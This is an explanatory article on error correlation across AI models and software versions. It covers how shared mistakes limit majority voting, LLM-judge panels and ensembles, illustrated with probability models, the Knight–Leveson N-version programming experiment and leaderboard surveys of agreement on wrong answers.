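# Shared Errors Across AI Models: Error Correlation, Algorithmic Monoculture and Ensembles

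## What it means for AI models to fail together

AI models fail together when they get the same questions wrong more often than chance would explain. Researchers call the strength of this overlap error correlation. It matters because people increasingly use one model to check, grade or outvote another, and a second model helps only if it is right where the first is wrong. Research on this overlap draws on probability theory, tests of language models, and an older concern about what happens when many employers or lenders buy the same software.

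A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. It answers a question by continuing the text after it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, often multiple-choice, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Most models choose their words with some randomness, so one model can give different answers to the same question. In repeated sampling, a tester asks the same model the same question many times and counts the answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 50 samples per question.

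An ensemble combines the answers of several models, or of several runs of one model, into a single answer. In a plurality vote, the most common answer wins. A survey of the field, *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), sorts ensembles by when they combine outputs. A router picks a suitable model before any of them answers. Other systems merge the models' outputs word by word or step by step as the models generate them. Voting and cascades both work on finished answers. A cascade tries a cheap model first and moves on to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. In a mixture of agents, several models write drafts and another model merges them.

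All of these rely on redundancy, which helps when failures are independent. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and a second wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first model also makes every error the second makes, both accept it 5% of the time, ten times as often, although neither model has become less accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses these numbers and calls it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. Someone who relies on disagreement between the models to spot errors would be alerted to nine in ten of the second model's mistakes if the errors were independent, but to none if they were fully shared.

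Shared errors can create false confidence because two models that agree look the same from outside whether they are both right or both wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55 to 59% of the questions in three medical benchmarks, and 13 to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. The rate depends on the model, and was 6% rather than 13% on one benchmark with HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten LLM judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. Even this seemingly mild correlation left the ten judges with about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, a figure known as the effective number of votes.

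### Runs, models and institutions

Errors can repeat across runs of one model, across different models, and across the institutions that use them. A remedy for one kind of repetition may have no effect on another.

A riddle that circulated on social media in February 2026 shows the difference between asking one model repeatedly and asking different models. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, an informal test by a company that runs a gateway to many models, asked each model ten times. Thirty-three models answered "walk" every time, five answered "drive" every time, and fifteen gave mixed answers. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, so the majority of its answers was right. For a model that was wrong all ten times, the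 majority would almost certainly still have been wrong after more runs. Switching to another model probably wouldn't have helped either, since 42 models answered "walk" and only 11 answered "drive" when Wunderlich asked each model just once.

The car wash question became famous because models miss it, so it can't show how common such traps are. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 142 everyday questions that each hide an unstated requirement. The models averaged 84% correct overall but only 62% on questions where, as at the car wash, some object has to be at the destination, so the weakness is real and fairly specific to that kind of question.

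When a model is sampled repeatedly, the part of its error that repeats across runs is called bias (in the statistical sense, not prejudice), and the part that changes from run to run is called variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a multiple-choice question, where bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently among the options. Older statistical work usually uses variance to mean how much the answer changes when engineers retrain the model from a different random start or on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and vary only the sampling and the examples in the prompt.

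A model can make the same error consistently even when most other models don't make it. Suppose a model always gives the wrong year for a certain treaty. For that model the error is pure bias, so rerunning the model won't remove it, but if most other models give the right year, they will outvote it. Consistency within one model therefore doesn't show that other models share the error. Ding's audit included GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a graduate-level science test. At least four fifths of the samples agreed in 77% of the records, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. This is strong evidence of bias in GPT-4.1, but only a separate comparison can show whether other companies' models share its errors. Ding made a small exploratory comparison with three of Anthropic's Claude models. For the two smaller sizes, GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often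 than expected by chance.

For institutions, shared failures are counted by person instead of by question. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to algorithms that share components such as training data. Outcome homogenization means that the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker more often than would happen by chance. Bommasani and colleagues measure it as the ratio of the observed share of people who fail everywhere to the share expected if the decisions were unrelated. If two employers each reject half of all applicants independently, a quarter of the applicants are rejected by both. If both employers use the same algorithm, half are rejected by both, and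 the ratio is 2.

Monoculture can arise from one popular model, even if different models don't make the same errors. If every firm licenses that model, they all share quirks that other models would have outvoted. Bommasani and colleagues cite the hiring-software vendor HireVue, which had 700 companies as customers in 2021. But a bad outcome is not always an error, since every firm may rightly reject an aspiring lawyer who has not passed the bar exam. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also question the usual comparison with farming, where a single crop can fail all at once. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which candidates go without a job but not how many.

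### The same question or the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a question wrong and still give different answers, because there are usually several possible wrong answers. Only some measures of shared error take this into account. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compares image classifiers with human observers, records only whether each response is right or wrong. It then subtracts the overlap expected by chance, because accurate models will often both be right even without any connection between them. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. "Independent" here means that each model's errors fall on a random subset of the questions. Researchers measure excess agreement against a baseline assumption like this one, called a null model, and the choice of null model matters a good deal.

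In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) criticize right-or-wrong counts because they rate two models as perfectly consistent even when both are always wrong and give different answers. Their score, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares the models' answers and the probability each model gave to every option. It is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure called agreement when both wrong, which is the share of questions missed by both models on which they give the same wrong answer. With four options, random guessing among the three wrong ones would give a value of one third. This measure leaves out how often the two models miss the same question. On a two-option riddle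 such as the car wash, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

The distinction determines the outcome of a vote. The table below shows three models answering four questions with options A to D. Each model answers three of the four correctly in all three scenarios, which differ only in where the errors fall. Each cell lists the three models' answers, then the result of a plurality vote.

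| Question (correct answer) | Errors on different questions | Errors on one question, different wrong answers | Errors on one question, same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | B, A, A → A | A, A, A → A | A, A, A → A |
| 2 (C) | C, D, C → C | C, C, C → C | C, C, C → C |
| 3 (B) | B, B, A → B | B, B, B → B | B, B, B → B |
| 4 (D) | D, D, D → D | A, B, C → no winner | A, A, A → A (wrong) |
| Vote correct | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4, with a visible split | 3 of 4, with a unanimous error |

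When three models each miss a different question, the majority vote corrects all three errors and scores higher than any single model. If all three miss question 4 with different answers, the vote cannot find the right answer, but the user can see that they disagree. If they all give the same wrong answer, the user sees no sign of the error. A user without the answer key would see disagreement on three questions in the first case and none in the last, and might well trust the last group more, even though its vote is the one that is wrong.

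Scattered errors do even less harm in a larger group. If two of five models are right and the other three each choose a different wrong option, the right answer wins with two votes, but it loses if those three choose the same option. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove more generally that when one model answers repeatedly, a confident wrong consensus requires the votes to concentrate on a single wrong answer. If the model's errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, agreement above one half guarantees that the leading answer is correct. With an even three-way split, the threshold falls to one third. They also tested three vision-language models on the same chart drawn in eight styles. When the leading answer was wrong, the errors were usually concentrated, so agreement would typically have had to exceed two thirds or three quarters to guarantee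 a correct answer.

Real groups of models mix all the patterns in the table. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. All 15 models got the same 95 questions right and the same 5 wrong, and the other 205 had a mix of right and wrong answers. The all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model misses, was 1.6%. The oracle accuracy, the score of a selector that always picks a correct answer if any model gives one, was therefore 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that no router, vote or cascade can beat the oracle accuracy, because no model answers the remaining questions correctly.

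The 15 models' vote was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared misconceptions, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They give no chance baseline for that figure, and when only two or three models miss a question, they can easily agree by chance. Their conclusion that voting "does not help" is also too strong. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so the vote beat a typical member by almost ten points and lost only to the strongest few. Still, 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so dependence between the models lowered the vote's accuracy considerably. Part of that dependence may arise because some questions are harder for every model.

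### What is in dispute

A shared mistake is not by itself evidence of a shared goal. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. A model with such an objective would err steadily, but a steady error can also come from a misleading cue, a gap in the training data, or a mistake in the answer key. In the car-wash case, the wrong answers all focused on the short distance. Li and colleagues varied that distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. In each model, the preference for walking weakened with distance along much the same curve whether or not the car had to come along, which looks like a common shortcut. But matching errors can't establish even a common method, since Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

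One view is that models from different companies, with different designs and training data, will fail in different cases, so a diverse ensemble's failures will be close to random. Kim and colleagues say much of the work on combining models assumes this without testing it. A competing view is that as models become more capable, they converge in their remaining errors as well as in their right answers, a trend Goel and colleagues reported in 2025. How much an ensemble can gain depends on how well each view describes real models.

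A pair of models can become safer to rely on even as each becomes a weaker check on the other. Suppose two models each err on 20% of questions, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. They fail together on 7.2% of questions. If both improve until they err on 5%, while the correlation rises to 0.5, they fail together on only 2.6%. But when one model errs, the other is now right less than half the time, down from nearly two thirds.

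## What probability theory says about combining voters that err together

The mathematical case for voting goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published the result now called the jury theorem. Suppose a group chooses between two answers, its members err independently, and each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. A majority vote of three or more members (an odd number, to avoid ties) is then more accurate than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

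If three voters err independently and each is right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such voters, the majority is right about 94% of the time. When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, if each of three voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

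The condition of equal accuracy matters too. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a plain majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the best voter alone. The standard remedy is to weight each vote by the logarithm of a/(1 − a), where a is the voter's accuracy. The best voter here gets a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the two weaker voters can't overrule it. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) include a proof of this rule in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, and also prove that someone who can use only k independent voters should take the k most accurate ones. Both results require independent errors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call the assumption of independence fragile for language models, which often share training data and respond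 alike to the same prompt.

### How much an extra vote is worth

The simplest way to bring in dependence is to ask how steady an average of votes is. Write each voter's error as 1 when the voter is wrong and 0 when right. A voter who is wrong with probability p has an error variance of p(1 − p). Suppose all N voters have the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same error correlation, ρ. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

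σ²/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Independent voters would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent voters whose average would be just as steady, which is the effective number of votes:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. Doubling the group to sixteen raises that only to 2.9, and no group with this correlation can exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies the same limit to a pool of 13 LLM judges. On two of its datasets, the average correlation between judges was 0.49, so the panel could never be equivalent to more than about two independent votes, no matter how many similar judges it included.

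The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from one neighborhood tend to give similar answers, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits it to a 1965 work by Kish. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives a true ratio of variances for the judges' raw errors only when all the judges have the same error variance. It also describes an average, whereas a vote depends on whether more than half the voters are wrong on a given question. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel still outperformed each of its members. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were worth about two votes and did not meaningfully beat their best member on any dataset.

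Correlation can also be negative, in which case the effective number of votes exceeds the actual number. If three models each miss one question in four, and no two miss the same question, the correlation between any two is −1/3. The formula then gives an effective number of nine independent votes.

### A limit that more voters cannot remove

To find the error of the vote itself, one needs a fuller picture of how the errors arise. Turkmen and colleagues use a shared-factor model. Each question has a hidden value U, which is the same for all voters and low when the question tends to trip them up. Each voter also has a private piece of luck, ξ, on that question. Both follow the standard bell curve. The voter's score is

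Z = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ

and the voter is wrong when Z falls below a cutoff, set so that errors occur at the right overall rate. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between the hidden scores of two voters.

Now fix one question, and with it U. Only private luck still varies, so on that question the voters err independently, all with the same probability. In a very large group, the share of wrong votes settles at that probability. The majority is therefore wrong exactly on those questions where U is low enough to push the probability above one half. Write Φ(x) for the share of the bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation, which turns a share back into a cutoff. The voter's cutoff is Φ⁻¹(1 − a), and the probability passes one half when U falls below that cutoff divided by √r. The error of an unlimited group is thus

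Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √r)

For voters with 80% accuracy, the cutoff is −0.84. With a latent correlation r of 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −1.19, and about 12% of the bell curve lies below that. A majority vote of infinitely many such voters would therefore still be wrong about 12% of the time, compared with 20% for a single voter. This limit falls to zero as r approaches 0, which matches the jury theorem, and rises to 20% as r approaches 1, because the voters then all give the same answer.

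Turkmen and colleagues prove that when both answers are equally likely and all voters are alike in this sense, no way of combining the votes does better than a majority vote. The remaining uncertainty comes from U, which nobody observes.

The effective number of votes uses the correlation between right/wrong indicators, not the latent correlation. The indicator correlation is lower because reducing a score to right or wrong discards information. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.5 means that two voters are both wrong on 8.7% of questions, which gives a correlation of only 0.29 between the indicators. Putting 0.29 into the limiting formula by mistake would give an expected error of about 6% instead of 12%.

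The gap between latent and indicator correlation also changes with accuracy. A latent correlation of 0.5 produces an indicator correlation of 0.33 for voters who are right half the time, 0.29 at 80% accuracy and 0.20 at 95%. So if models became more accurate while their latent correlation stayed the same, their measured error correlation would fall. Comparisons of error correlation between weak and strong models have to account for this.

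Chen found an average indicator correlation of 0.53 and an average latent correlation of 0.78 among 67 models on a mathematics benchmark. Using the indicator correlation instead of the latent one in a shared-factor model lowered the predicted rate at which all 67 models fail from 2.1% to 0.16%. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

To estimate the latent correlation r, researchers count how often two models are both wrong and solve for the r that would produce that count. Turkmen and colleagues found an average of 0.55 for 12 models on medical questions recast as true-or-false items. The average was 0.90 for judging whether film reviews were positive, a task on which the models were 91 to 96% accurate. At a correlation of 0.90, a group of voters who are each 94% accurate could at best reduce its error from 6% to about 5%.

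### Two voters, then three

For two models, correlation and accuracy together determine everything about joint failure. If the models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This is the definition of correlation rearranged. The term p₁p₂ is how often both models would err if their errors were independent, and the rest is the excess due to correlation. Gorbett and colleagues use the identity to show that a partner with less correlated errors is not always better. Suppose a model errs on 10% of questions. If its partner errs on 5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both err on about 2.5% of questions. If the partner instead errs on 10% and the correlation is 0.2, both err on 2.8%.

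The error rates alone also constrain how often two models can both be wrong, through limits called the Fréchet bounds. The joint rate is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 when that number is positive, so two models that err on 70% and 60% of questions must both err on at least 30%. The same bounds limit the correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the correlation can be at most 0.69, which it reaches when the weaker model also misses every question the better one misses. A correlation of 0.6 between two such models is therefore close to complete overlap, although it may look moderate.

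With three voters, knowing how often each pair is wrong together is no longer enough. Chen illustrates this with two groups of three voters, each of whom is wrong half the time. In the first group, the number of wrong voters is always even. Nobody is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three quarters. In the second group, the number is always odd. All three voters are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different voter is the only one wrong on each of the other three quarters.

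In both groups, any two voters err like two independent coin tosses. Both are wrong on a quarter of the questions, both are right on a quarter, and the correlation is zero. The effective number of votes is three in both groups. Yet the majority is wrong on three quarters of the questions in the even group and on one quarter in the odd group. The three voters are never all wrong together in the even group, but they are on a quarter of the questions in the odd group. With three fully independent voters, the majority would be wrong on half the questions and all three would be wrong on one eighth.

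If the questions have two options, someone who knew the pattern could answer all of them correctly. In the even group, a lone dissenter is always right. In the odd group, the majority is right whenever the voters split, and a unanimous answer is always wrong. Dependence between errors can therefore be useful when its structure is known, and Turkmen and colleagues make the same point more generally. But learning the structure takes labeled data. Twelve voters choosing between two options can produce 4,096 vote patterns. When Turkmen and colleagues tried to learn from data which answer each pattern favored, the results got worse for large groups because many patterns hardly ever occurred.

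### The ceiling on choosing among answers

The all-wrong rate, the share of cases in which every member is wrong, limits accuracy more firmly than any correlation does. Any rule that returns one of the members' answers must be wrong in all of those cases, so its accuracy can't exceed the oracle accuracy, which is one minus the all-wrong rate.

The most such a rule can gain over the best single model is therefore that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate, though it may not be possible to gain that much. In the Colombian law test, the maximum gain was 9.5% minus 1.6%, or 7.9 points, and the plain vote achieved none of it.

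The gap between the majority vote and the ceiling consists of questions that the majority gets wrong but at least one model in the minority gets right. Yang and colleagues built a system that finds the points where the models' chains of reasoning diverge and has another model compare the arguments there. It recovered the right answer in 65% of such cases on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% on a set of competition problems. A majority vote, by definition, recovers none of them. The models were small, but the result shows that their reasoning contains information that a vote count leaves out.

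A model that writes a new answer can exceed the ceiling, because the proof covers only rules that return an existing one. Given two failed solutions to a problem, it may combine the correct first half of one with the correct second half of the other. Averaging can do the same for numerical estimates. If the true value is 100, guesses of 90 and 110 are both wrong, but their mean is right. In the odd group above, returning the opposite of every unanimous answer raises accuracy from the ceiling of 75% to 100%. But a model that writes its own answer can also be wrong when one of the drafts was right.

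### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers tested the independence assumption decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Related schemes were in use by the mid-1980s. For instance, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. The predicted benefits depended on the belief that people working separately make unrelated mistakes.

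In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that belief statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

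Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. At least three versions failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

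The faults behind these failures were mostly ordinary human mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. But versions with the same fault didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because computers have limited precision. Each of their versions failed between 71 and 206 times because of this fault, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

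The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little for the result to count against the method done properly. They also cited their own later study, in which only one pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that what matters to a vote is whether the versions fail at the same time, not whether their faults are identical. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the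 program that affected the same inputs.

Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a vote has not completely failed when a majority of versions fail but give different wrong outputs, because it does not return a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it produces no output when one is needed. Joseph's point also applies to language models, and which view is right depends on the use. An aircraft may need an answer at every moment, whereas someone checking a model's work can look into the disagreement.

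On the narrow question of independence, the evidence favors Knight and Leveson. They report that a NASA project with 20 versions from four universities reached the same conclusion, and that one of their critics took part in it. But they never claimed that voting was useless, and their figures show a substantial benefit. A single version failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, while groups of three deciding by majority vote failed about 40 times per million. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed about once per million. Voting therefore made the system roughly 17 times more reliable, compared with the factor of more than 600 expected under independence.

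Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require. Coincident failures would be too rare to observe in any practical amount of testing, yet they would dominate the risk.

AI systems have now repeated the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, produce 69 programs from the 1986 specification. The 48 that passed the acceptance test then faced a million inputs. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed with the number that independence would predict:

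| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs had fewer coincident failures than the students', but the excess over chance was much larger in Pascal and Rust, at around 70 times. The totals for the three languages are almost the same, which suggests that largely the same inputs caused failures in all of them. As in 1986, every version came from one specification, so these results can't separate the agents' habits from peculiarities of the task.

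### How uneven difficulty produces shared failure

Programs written in complete isolation can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this by giving each input a difficulty θ, the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the average chance of joint failure is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. If the versions failed independently, the chance would be only the square of the average θ. The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

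Suppose half the inputs never cause a failure, and each input in the other half makes a version fail 40% of the time. A version then fails on 20% of inputs. If failures were independent across the whole set, two versions would fail together on 4% of inputs. Instead, they never fail together on the easy half and do so 16% of the time on the hard half, for an average of 8%. Their failures therefore have a correlation of 0.25 across the whole set, even though the two versions fail independently on any given input.

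Independence can therefore mean that the programmers worked independently or that their programs' failures are independent, and the first does not guarantee the second. When researchers measure excess agreement against a null model of random errors, uneven difficulty alone will make models look connected.

The shared-factor model and the common-shock model that Chen uses make different assumptions about how difficulty varies across questions. In the common-shock model, everyone fails on a small set of questions and errs independently at a constant rate on the rest. In every model of this kind, the majority of a very large group is wrong on exactly those questions where difficulty exceeds one half, and all its members fail only where difficulty is 100%. The table compares five cases, each with two-option questions and voters who are 80% accurate.

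| How difficulty varies | Two voters both wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of a very large group wrong | Whole large group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every question | 4% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% on half, 40% on half | 8% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared factor, latent correlation 0.5 | 8.7% | 16.1% | 11.7% | 0% |
| 100% on 6.9% of questions, 14.1% on the rest | 8.7% | 11.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
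| 0% on three quarters, 80% on a quarter | 16% | 22.4% | 25% | 0% |

When difficulty never exceeds 40%, voters fail together twice as often as chance predicts, but a large enough vote is still always right. The effective number of votes doesn't reflect this, because it can never exceed four in that case. The shared-factor and common-shock groups look identical when voters are compared only in pairs, but a large vote errs on 12% of questions in one group and 7% in the other, and the group with the better vote has the worse ceiling. When most voters err on the same quarter of the questions, voting does harm, and a larger group does more harm. The journal version of Eckhardt and Lee (1985) includes a condition for when several software versions beat one.

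Two studies offer evidence on which case is closest to real language models. For their medical test, Turkmen and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of the shared-factor model, in which each pair of language models has its own latent correlation. It closely matched how often any given number of the 12 language models failed together. Chen tried both the simple and the flexible version on the mathematics benchmark. Both predicted too few questions that every language model misses, and Chen takes this as a sign of something like a common shock. The findings are compatible, since Chen's discrepancy was absent for pairs and grew with the size of the pool, up to 67 language models.

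Improving each voter can make the remaining failures more likely to coincide. Popov and Littlewood studied this effect in software debugging in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004). Testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. Suppose two versions each fail half the time on a hard tenth of inputs and 5% of the time on the rest. When one fails, the other also fails in 29% of cases. If testing lowers the 5% to 1% but doesn't change the failure rate on hard inputs, that share rises to 43%, even though joint failures become slightly rarer and neither version has copied anything from the other.

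Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are hard for all versions. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), dropped that assumption and let versions come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that two versions, one from each method, both fail on an input is the product of the input's difficulties under the two methods. Averaged over inputs, this chance equals the product of the two overall failure rates plus the covariance between the difficulties, which can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative.

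In the earlier example, half the inputs are easy and half are hard. If a second method finds the opposite half hard, each version still fails on 20% of inputs. Two versions from the same method fail together on 8% of inputs, but two versions from different methods never fail together. If the two patterns of difficulty were unrelated, the mixed pair would fail together on 4%, the same rate as if failures were independent. More generally, if same-method pairs fail together equally often for both methods, a mixed pair fails together no more often than they do, and less often unless each input is equally hard for both methods.

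That is a reason to prefer variety even when no one knows which inputs are hard, but it holds only on average. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that both theories describe a pair of versions drawn at random from all those the methods might produce. A specific pair may do much better or much worse.

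## Benchmark surveys of how often models share mistakes

Public leaderboards often store every model's answer to every question, so researchers can look for shared mistakes without running the models again. Kim and colleagues did this in 2025 with two leaderboards. The first, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, listed 2,041 of them. Kim and colleagues took the 500 most accurate and kept at most five from any individual who had retrained existing models, so that near-copies would not dominate the results. This left 349 models, with answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second leaderboard, Stanford University's Helm, added 71 models, many of them not open, from 15 companies, and 14,042 questions with four options each.

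When two models on Helm both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random guessing. On Hugging Face the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. The excess over chance was 40% of the maximum possible on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face, so the two leaderboards are closer than the raw averages suggest.

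Random guessing is a weak baseline because models have habits that can make them agree by accident. Two models that both choose option C too often will pick the same wrong answer more than one time in three. When comparing GPT-4.1 with the Claude models, Ding allowed for this by keeping how often each model chose each wrong letter and shuffling only which questions those choices belonged to. GPT-4.1's agreement with the two smaller Claude models exceeded this stricter baseline. With the largest, there were only 12 shared errors and the result was not statistically significant. All four models missed the same 6 of the 46 questions.

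Some pairs of models on Helm made nearly identical errors. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, which is unsurprising because Meta seems to have built one on a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. They both missed about 3,100 questions, or 22% of the test, and gave different wrong answers on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models, but separate training seems unlikely to produce such a close match. Buying both would have given a customer almost no variety.

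### Which pairs agree most

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how agreement changes with each characteristic of a pair while the others are held fixed. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more, although size itself hardly mattered once the regression included accuracy. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Kim and colleagues left architecture and size out of the Helm regression because Helm doesn't report them consistently.

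In the regression, agreement rises with each model's accuracy. The regression also includes an interaction term, the product of the two accuracies, each measured in standard deviations from the average. This product is positive when both models are above average or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. The table applies the published coefficients to pairs of models from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures) in which each model is one standard deviation above or below average.

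| Accuracy of the two models | Agreement when both wrong, Hugging Face | Agreement when both wrong, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both above average | 45% | 74% |
| One above, one below | 38% | 58% |
| Both below average | 39% | 52% |

Agreement rises by 22 points from the weak pair to the strong pair on Helm, but by only 5 on Hugging Face, where a mixed pair agrees about as often as a weak one. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues took only the better models from Hugging Face, which leaves a narrower range of accuracy to show a trend. The characteristics in the regression account for 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

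The trend on Hugging Face also depends on the measure. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues include the questions that only one of the two models missed, which always count as disagreements. The separate effects of each model's accuracy then disappear on Hugging Face and only the interaction remains, so two weak models agree as often as two strong ones. This is weak evidence against the trend, because the alternative measure gives accurate pairs lower scores even when errors are independent. If two models each err independently on half of all questions, both are wrong on a third of the questions that at least one of them misses. If each errs on a fifth, the share is a ninth. On Helm, strong pairs agree more often than weak pairs even on this measure.

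The 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, and the regressions are less precise than they look. Kim and colleagues note that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are nearly right, and that some questions are harder than others, so part of the trend could come from the questions.

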